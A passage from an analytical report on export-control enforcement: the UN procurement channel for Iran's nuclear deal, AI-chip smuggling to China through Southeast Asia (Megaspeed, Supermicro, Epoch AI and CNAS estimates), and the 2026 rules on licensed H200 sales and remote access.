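Sellers did not need approval for goods used to convert part of the Fordow enrichment plant to making stable isotopes, redesign the Arak reactor, or swap Iran's surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium. Governments did have to notify the Security Council ten days before these activities. Most equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, such as the Russian-built one at Bushehr, required only a notice within ten days of the transfer. The exporter still needed the right to verify in every case.

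Albright and Stricker objected most strongly to the exemption for Fordow, where Russian help with isotope centrifuges might also teach Iran something about enriching uranium. But diversion was easier to detect under these exemptions than under the one for goods sent to Russia's neighbors, because they removed only the need for approval and still required a notice, a known site and a right to inspect.

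### Few applications, none from China

Governments made six proposals in 2016 and ten more by mid-June 2017. Of those ten, the Security Council had approved five, one had been withdrawn and four were still under review. The total reached 37 by mid-2018, so governments submitted about 21 over the following year, compared with 16 in the first 17 months.

About two-thirds of the first 16 proposals came from Germany, and the rest from three other countries. The proposed items included machine tools, carbon fiber, capacitors and a measuring machine. Iran's car industry was the declared user in six cases and its oil and gas industry in two, and three items were for exhibitions. Some of the German proposals appear to have been for equipment that Germany had refused to license before the deal, so the channel gave some buyers a lawful way to get what they wanted.

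The channel was stricter than the number of formal refusals suggests. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium but never applied, because the Western powers, Russia and China told it they would not approve the sale.

*Iran Nuclear Deal Procurement Channel Update* (Albright and Stricker, March 2018) reported that applications were still fewer than expected and that none had come from China, long a source of illicit supplies for Iran. Albright and Stricker suspected that Chinese companies were selling listed goods to Iran without approval. They had no evidence of banned sales from the United States, Europe or Japan.

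There was better evidence that Iran was still buying illicitly for its missiles. An intelligence report from the German state of Baden-Württemberg described Iranian attempts in 2016 to obtain precision manufacturing equipment for missiles. This shows that Iran's secret buying networks were still active, but it is weaker evidence that they were bypassing the nuclear channel, because missile goods came under separate UN restrictions and only some were also on the nuclear lists.

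### American sanctions and the end of the channel

The United States left the deal in May 2018. That August it restored sanctions on Iran's car industry, which had been the channel's main declared customer, and in November it restored those on oil and banking. The channel still existed, but a European company with UN approval for a sale could lose its American business or its bank over it. Exporters therefore had a strong new reason to avoid lawful sales, so any drop in applications after that would be weak evidence of whether Iranian factories were buying illicitly.

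The Security Council's rules were due to expire on October 18, 2025. In late August, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of serious breaches of the deal and began a procedure to restore the earlier UN sanctions, which took effect a month later. Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid and held that the rules expired in October as scheduled. Under either interpretation, the channel had closed by the end of October.

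### What an underused channel means

Low use of the approved route could mean that Iranian buyers were getting listed goods elsewhere. They had decades of experience buying from smugglers, which let them avoid providing an end-use certificate or giving a foreign government the right to visit.

It could also mean that there were few lawful sales to make. A factory may need a listed machine only once in ten years, or manage with a simpler one that needs no approval. Its bank may refuse to handle the payment, or the exporter may decide that one sale is not worth months of paperwork. The rise in applications up to mid-2018 fits this explanation somewhat better, since companies would need time to learn a new procedure. But it does not rule out some smuggling, and it does not explain why China made no applications. A similar question arose later about Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, when licensed sales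 to China were low.

The two explanations imply different patterns of ordinary trade. If weak demand or fear of sanctions kept applications down, the same exporters should also have sold Iran fewer unlisted machines. If a country sold Iran many machine tools but never applied to sell a listed one, smuggling becomes more likely. Customs data can reveal such a pattern but cannot establish which explanation is right, because tariff categories are much broader than the control lists and the country might make only simple machines.

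Inspecting the machines would be a better test. Suppose 2% of the machine tools a country sells to Iran are advanced enough to need approval, and the country has never applied for it. An inspector who examined 150 of the country's machine tools in Iran at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that needed approval. The manufacturer's records could then show when that machine was made and who first bought it, which matters because a machine that reached Iran before 2016 would not have broken this rule.

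Nobody could run that test. The right to verify came with an approval, so it covered only goods that had gone through the channel. No exporting government had a right to inspect a machine that a trader had smuggled in. IAEA inspectors had wide access to nuclear sites, but they did not routinely check machine tools in car factories.

The channel made some breaches easier to prove. The Security Council gave each successful applicant a letter of approval that could travel with the goods, so a customs officer who recognized a listed item bound for Iran could ask for the letter. But a smuggler would describe the item as something simpler, as Toshiba Machine did, or name a buyer in another country. The proposals were also confidential, so an outside researcher who spotted a listed machine in Iran would not know whether the Security Council had approved it.

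UNMOVIC later concluded that export licenses based only on end-user certificates could not prevent dual-use goods from reaching Iraq through other countries. It recommended combining national export controls with on-site inspections and notices of each sale from both the exporting and importing sides. All three were briefly in place in Iraq, and inspectors noticed the unreported equipment from the "local market" during that period.

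## AI chips sold abroad without a license, October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 the United States all but banned the sale of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, but until November 2026 an American company could sell the same chips to most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia without a license. The US government therefore had no license file showing who was supposed to have them, and a rack of them in a Malaysian data center was not in itself evidence of a violation. Under the UN rules for Iraq and Iran, by contrast, the arrival of a listed machine without approval was a breach, whoever had it.

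### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds, or any computer containing one. When it revised the rule a year later, BIS (2023) explained that China wanted such chips for AI models that would help it surpass American military power.

Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China. Its A100 and H100 exceeded the thresholds, so it released the A800 and H800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. When BIS restricted those too in late 2023, Nvidia introduced the H20, L20 and L2. Exporters in the 1990s had likewise switched to computers rated just under 2,000 MTOPS.

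The 2023 revision, which took effect on November 17, extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries that raised national security or missile concerns, apart from close allies. BIS would normally approve sales to many of these countries, but would normally refuse sales to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The revision also required a license for sales to buyers anywhere in the world whose head office or ultimate parent was in China, and BIS would normally refuse these too.

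Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were outside these groups of countries. A company selling chips there mainly had to satisfy itself that the buyer was not Chinese-owned and would not send the chips to China. It could then ship them without a license application, a review by other government departments or conditions on the buyer. Sellers had much the same discretion as supercomputer exporters in 1996, who decided for themselves whether a buyer was civilian.

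Nvidia often could not make that judgment. It sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, so the firm that vets the final buyer may be several sales away from Nvidia. The rules also did not bar chip sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. McGuire (2026) calls this a loophole in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

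### Doubts about what was legal

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with terms that varied by country group. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Sales to Southeast Asia therefore stayed license-free for another 18 months.

The announcement also left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved that test into its new licensing system, which BIS had now stopped enforcing. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the test still applied. The requirement dated from 2023, so sellers had needed a license all along to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS added that genuine data center operators could keep using the chips they already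 had until further notice.

A company that sold chips to such a subsidiary during that year could argue that it had honestly misread the rules. This argument is weaker than the one that ended the Matrix Churchill trial, which relied on a minister's encouragement.

A second dispute concerns chips that Chinese companies use but never own. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the dispute to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover the sale of computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. On that reading, a Malaysian data center could lawfully buy chips without a license and rent them to a company in Beijing. When BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026, it also made claims about the legal status of past rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim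 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), written by lawyers who advise the industry, calls these claims "significant but contestable". If BIS tries to punish past rentals, the operators can cite its own opinions in their defense.

### Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, began as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS announced the headquarters test, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, to a new Singapore company. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire, drawing on The New York Times, writes that it had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed the Chinese technology group Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought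 AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

In December 2025 Bloomberg tried to work out where the chips were. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarizes its findings. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data showed that since 2023 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips. More than half were from Blackwell, a newer and more powerful generation than the H100. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed's equipment at its data centers and found the equivalent of some 86,000 chips, according to a passage from Bloomberg quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks computing power. The comparison is the one nuclear inspectors make:

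136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unaccounted for.

That is 37% of the imports, far more than the 1% or so that inspectors attribute to measurement error in a plutonium plant. But a plant operator also records everything that leaves and counts the stock on a known date. Some of Megaspeed's chips may have been in storage or waiting for installation, and it may have lawfully resold others outside China. Nvidia may also have finished its count before November 2025, when the customs data ended. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China.

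Megaspeed denies breaking any law. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited the data centers several times, that all the chips were accounted for and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. The claim about the chips is hard to reconcile with a count of 86,000, unless Nvidia later found the rest or was counting something different. The claim about ownership is also disputed. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a network of owners who may have ties to China.

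The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments did not disclose what the inspection found.

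Nvidia's decision did not bind other sellers. BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Gioino's *Troubling and potentially telling* (2026) said that BIS had not issued an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed either. BIS uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a license for a particular customer. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres could buy chips inside the United States without a license.

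Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of December 1, 2026. Singapore police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases. They found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the police are still investigating the company and six other people.

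Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when Megaspeed was buying its chips and no relation to Alice Huang, told two House committees in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. After an 11-hour interview on December 1, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. In the account Gioino quotes, Meeks did not say that those chips came from Megaspeed. The committee's Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold Megaspeed.

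A license would have made it much easier to act on the missing chips. The presence of the machine tools at Nanchang was itself a breach of their license. Megaspeed bought its chips without a license, so there was no approved address, and failing to account for 50,000 of them would not by itself break American export rules. Prosecutors would have to show that chips went to China, or that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company and its suppliers had needed licenses from the start.

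### The Supermicro indictment

The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Federal prosecutors have charged several employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China, and have arrested an executive. Epoch AI estimates that this sum corresponds to about 80,000 chips, and believes that the front company is not Megaspeed.

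The amount that reached China is less certain. Prosecutors specify $510 million of servers, all from April and May 2025. But they also allege that the front company could not have stored or used what it bought, and that most of it went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China. If the employees knew where the servers were going, the sales needed a license from the beginning, even though they looked exempt.

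In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that courts had yet to rule on most of the smuggling allegations it had collected. One exception is a case involving the company Hao Global, where a plea deal supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

The Supermicro case also took a long time to become public. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the indictment, so a count of public cases made in between would have missed the biggest one. BIS may now know of other cases of that size that are not yet public.

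### Two ways to estimate the total

Epoch AI used these and other cases to estimate how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It measured the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. A Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100, and an older A100 counts as less than one.

The first method starts with chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that computing power. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, counting anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000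 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method starts with the black market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters have interviewed dozens of vendors there. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. For example, 75 vendors each selling 2,000 chips a year would sell 150,000. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total would be about 183,000. The actual inputs are very uncertain. For 2025, they range from 20 to 200 vendors and from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for a typical vendor. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

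Epoch AI combined the two, with more weight on the first. Its final estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, China would have smuggled more computing power than it bought legally or made itself. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

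The combined range is narrower than either of the two ranges it was made from. Averaging two estimates narrows the range when their errors are independent, but these two share some evidence. Five of the 12 alleged cases are on both lists, and some of the servers that reporters saw for sale in 2025 may have been the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The published range is therefore probably too narrow.

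### The assumed detection rate

The most important number in the first method is the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators have noticed, and nobody knows what it is. Suppose that, after discounting for errors, the known cases add up to 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total then depends almost entirely on the assumed rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
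|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 |

Epoch AI gives two 90% ranges for this rate: 10% to 80% in the main text, with a median of 25%, and 10% to 60% in a footnote, with a median of 24.5%. The discrepancy hardly affects the middle or top of the estimate, but in the example above, an upper limit of 80% instead of 60% lowers the smallest plausible total by a quarter.

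The median comes partly from studies of other crimes, which found detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some illicit trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable for a supplier that ships for months under its own name, but less convincing for a shell company that places one order and disappears.

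The estimate cannot show whether license-free sales helped smugglers hide, because Epoch AI assumes the same detection rate for all chips. If those sales did help, the rate would be lower for chips that passed through countries such as Malaysia than for chips from places where every sale needed a license.

### The CNAS estimate

The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large numbers of chips and re-export some of them. The second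 route closely resembles what investigators suspect of Megaspeed, although CNAS published its study six months before Bloomberg's investigation.

Epoch AI compares its figures with those of CNAS and with an estimate for 2025 by the newsletter ChinaTalk. In H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), by CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
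| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), by ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's medians for computing power are about 50% higher in both years, largely because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer chips. Its 2024 estimate of the number of chips is only about 24% higher, at 169,000 against 136,000.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for 2024 from CNAS and ChinaTalk built its projection on the CNAS figure. All three could therefore share the same mistake, and they also rely on many of the same newspaper reports. For its one separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. But it called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a vendor can advertise chips it does not have.

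### What trade records catch

Customs data could be an alternative to newspaper reports. C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, about 0.5% of the amount in the Supermicro indictment.

C4ADS says it almost certainly understated the trade because it counted only chips named in the records it had. In June 2026, for example, Malaysian customs officers opened 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that were awaiting re-export as ordinary computer parts, and found AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). A search for Nvidia's products in the customs data would have missed this cargo, which was worth nearly as much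 as all 50 shipments C4ADS had found.

Import totals are also hard to interpret. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics chips in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025). The rise coincided with the alleged Supermicro shipments, but companies were also building data centers in Malaysia and buying chips for them legally. Mirror trade data do not resolve the ambiguity, because a chip may enter Malaysia under one tariff heading and legally leave under another as part of a finished server.

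C4ADS found in Chinese government documents that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million from July 2025 to January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. The number of chips is tiny, but each purchase is strong evidence that someone broke the export rules, because there was almost no lawful way for a restricted chip to reach the buyer. The main innocent explanation is that someone exported the chip before the rules covered it.

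The camouflage effect was therefore strongest outside China. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, would raise suspicion in Shanghai but not in Kuala Lumpur. License-free trade gave smugglers the cover they needed for the first part of the journey, when they bought the chips and took them to a country where nobody would ask about them. China's legal H20s gave smuggled B200s much less cover, since anyone who knew a chip's model could tell them apart. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) later made licensed sales to China possible for one powerful model, the H200, so finding one there became less clear evidence of smuggling.

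### Did smuggling respond to the H20 ban?

A legal supply should also reduce the demand for smuggled goods. The H20 offers a rough test. Nvidia could sell the chip to China without a license until April 2025, when the Commerce Department closed this legal supply by imposing a license requirement. The department lifted the restrictions in July. If legal H20s had been keeping buyers away from smugglers, smuggling should have risen in April and fallen after July.

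There is some evidence that smuggling increased under the restrictions. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, and Epoch AI writes that black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States first lifted the restrictions. Neither source gives a comparable count for the months just before April or just after July, so it is unclear how much of the $1 billion was new.

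Epoch AI also produced quarterly estimates, but these cannot settle the question. Its model assumes that each vendor could sell up to 40,000 chips a year during the ban, instead of 12,000, because the Financial Times had found one very large seller in that period. This assumption is sensible, but any rise in the estimates during those months is partly a result of it.

The arrival of Blackwell chips in the same months complicates the comparison further. Black-market buyers wanted one Blackwell model, the B200, more than any other chip. According to Epoch AI's figures, the $1 billion of smuggled chips provided about 44,000 H100-equivalents. China's legal H20 imports, worth nearly $18 billion, provided about 220,000, or roughly 12,000 per billion dollars. Even at black-market prices, smuggled chips provided more than three times as much computing power per dollar. This measure probably undervalues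 the H20 because it ignores memory, which also matters when running AI models. Still, a company that wanted as much computing power as possible had a reason to buy smuggled B200s whether or not the H20 was legal.

After the United States lifted its restrictions, China itself restricted H20 imports and legal sales did not resume as expected, so the reopening was not a clean test either. Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market then recovered. If it did, the cause could have been China's limits, the appeal of Blackwell chips or both.

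The H20 ban probably increased smuggling somewhat, because some Chinese companies that had been content with a legal chip could no longer buy one. But the legal and smuggled chips were even less alike than the two kinds of ivory in Hsiang and Sekar's theory, so each legal H20 probably displaced only a small amount of smuggled computing power.

### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the week after the first reports about Megaspeed and Jensen Huang, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule that took effect three days later. BIS usually writes its own rules, but it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on this one and that it was "written by" them.

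The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restores the 2023 license requirements for the country groups they covered. It also requires a license for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. A sale like those to Megaspeed would now require a license application that names the user and states the use, and BIS could attach conditions that an inspector could check.

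A large exclusion keeps sales to qualifying buyers in the five countries license-free if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, though the exporter must report them. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centers in Malaysia without waiting for approval, while officials receive a record of what it bought. This exemption is better than the earlier one because it preserves some of the information a license would have provided. But officials do not review the buyer before shipment, so someone who can pass off a front company as American will have an advantage, much as someone with a Singaporean address did before.

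The other main change concerns rented computing power. Under the new rule, a seller anywhere in the world needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

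Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also covers chips already installed if their operator later starts providing such customers with computing power above the threshold, whether or not the operator took part in the original sale. Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions".

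The new control will be harder to check than a ban on shipping, because counting chips does not reveal who is using them. The control depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale, and a seller who asks few questions may know little. A fixed threshold also gives buyers a reason to split their orders, as they did with Soviet heavy water in the 1980s. For example, a Chinese company might rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators.

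Smugglers may also move to countries where chips can still be sold without a license. India was on one of the routes C4ADS identified, and it is not among the five countries BIS added. Chinese-owned firms in the United States can still buy chips there without a license, according to McGuire, though shipping them on to Singapore or Malaysia will now generally require one.

The new licenses provide no records of the chips that companies sold over the previous four years. McGuire argues that investigators must now work with Nvidia and all of its customers to find out how many chips went to each data center in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. They would have to rely on invoices, customs declarations and site visits, and some of the buyers may no longer exist.

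## Licensed sales of the H200 chip to China, December 2025 to December 2026

Megaspeed's suppliers needed no license, so investigators had no licensing records to check its chips against. Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China were supposed to create such records for every buyer. The chip came out in 2023, after the United States had banned exports of such chips to China, so for its first two years an H200 found there had almost certainly been smuggled. On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In return, Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of the revenue, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

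The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell. It calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and the memory is faster.

### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. Its rule moved qualifying applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected this change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

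To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on total processing performance, and its memory must transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are within both limits, but Nvidia's B200 is not. Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm the specifications, normally by testing a sample it picks. Japan had no such test when Toshiba Machine passed off nine-axis machines as two-axis ones.

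The rule sets no minimum sample size. If one chip in every 100 were a mislabeled Blackwell, a laboratory that tested 50 would have about a 40% chance of finding one. A laboratory also cannot know where the chips will go next, and the rule does not require it to record their serial numbers.

The testing must take place in the United States, and the new policy covers only exports from there. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from other countries, for transfers within China, and for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Every lawful H200 in China should therefore have an American license and an American export declaration. A chip without them is in breach of the export controls, much like a listed machine that reached Iran outside the UN channel.

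The volume cap limits a supplier's exports of each chip to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to American users since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send China 500,000. The cap tells BIS the maximum number of lawful H200s in China, so a count above that number would prove smuggling even if nobody could identify the smuggled chips. But the cap does not limit what any one buyer receives. It also does not shrink when American customers move to newer chips, because it counts all past sales.

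The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers. This condition has almost no bearing on diversion.

The licensing conditions require the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the physical security at the buyer's site, and submit the buyer's account of how it screens its own customers. As with an end-user certificate, somebody must check these documents against the facts to detect a lie. The security description at least implies a particular building that an inspector could visit.

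If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must list the intended remote users that are based in China or seven other countries, or have owners there. This could be the most useful condition, because a customer who appears in a data center's logs but not on the list would suggest a breach, and investigators would not have to establish what that customer had computed. However, the rule does not require the operator to keep those logs or hand them over.

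A cloud company must also agree to get BIS's approval before it transfers the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license. Read literally, this would bar a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download unless BIS approved. Publication would be easy to notice, but proving which chips trained the model would require the company's own records.

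BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. The rule does not require an inventory after delivery, although BIS's program for approved data centers requires one every six months. BIS can add this requirement to an individual license.

### Many licenses and few deliveries

On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

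In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips. BIS had approved more than 879,000 of them, about a quarter, from December 2025 through May 2026. License files are normally confidential, and the committee called this the most detailed public disclosure ever under the export control law.

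EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

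The number 75,000 recurs often, which suggests that BIS had set a standard maximum for each license. In the tables, dated May 11, BIS still marked these transactions "Approved, not shipped".

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the same House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He did not give a number. He also said buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of purchase, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that opposes the sales. He did not say whether any inspections had taken place.

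By then the main obstacle was China's government, which wanted the country's companies to rely less on American technology and approved H200 imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of the H200s the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

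Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter that ended in October, or about 2% of its revenue. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced on November 17 that the company had stopped these sales. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no sales of AI chips for data centers in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

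Low use of an approved route is usually hard to interpret, as it was in Iran. For the H200, Beijing's limits explain much of the low use, so the low sales are not good evidence that Chinese companies preferred to buy from smugglers.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report (reprinted in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). This figure is hard to reconcile with the other published numbers.

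The license tables include about 307,000 chips for buyers not listed above. Even if all of those were Nvidia's, BIS had approved at most 579,000 Nvidia chips by May. A fully licensed stockpile of 600,000 would therefore have needed more approvals after May, even if suppliers had shipped every chip approved by then.

The sales figures are even harder to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. Sales of $2.4 billion would mean a price of $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price for an H200. At $20,000 each, which is probably still too low, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 chips. Earlier sales cannot account for the rest if exports were still minimal in mid-July. Perhaps suppliers moved chips to Hong Kong before Nvidia counted them as sold, or the stockpile includes chips that never had a license. The anonymous sources may also be wrong.

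BIS could resolve the conflict between the numbers by comparing its licenses with the export declarations and a count of the chips in the warehouses. Outsiders know about the conflict only because a congressman published usually secret records.

Chips in storage are also at risk of diversion. McDonnell Douglas's machine tools were diverted while their buyer had no finished building to put them in, and the unused H200s are in a similar position. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already moved through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many.

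Whether this was diversion depends on who received the chips. If Tencent had brought in its own licensed chips by avoiding Chinese customs, it would have evaded Beijing's limits, but the American license might still have allowed it to use them. If an intermediary had sold Tencent's licensed chips to somebody else, that would be diversion through the licensed channel. The chips might also never have been licensed. Only serial numbers and delivery records could distinguish these cases.

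A physical count would be easiest in Hong Kong, while the chips are still in storage. Once they are spread across mainland data centers, American inspectors will presumably need Chinese permission to visit, as they did to inspect supercomputers in the 1990s.

### Who passed the screening

Customer screening was meant to keep the chips from military users and front companies. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that *The New York Times* investigated two of the approved companies and found empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned Chinese military suppliers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) identifies one as New Matrix, a Beijing company with links to the blacklisted firm Wise Road. BIS had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers.

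New Matrix might assemble servers elsewhere or might have moved, so the empty office does not prove that the company is a front. But an assembler handles chips meant for other companies, so inspectors need to know where it works. An official who visited before approval could have asked New Matrix about this. BIS made only 54 such visits worldwide in fiscal 2025.

The House committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. If that is right, the application process at least gave officials a chance to see the names and refuse them, which they did not have with license-free sales in Malaysia.

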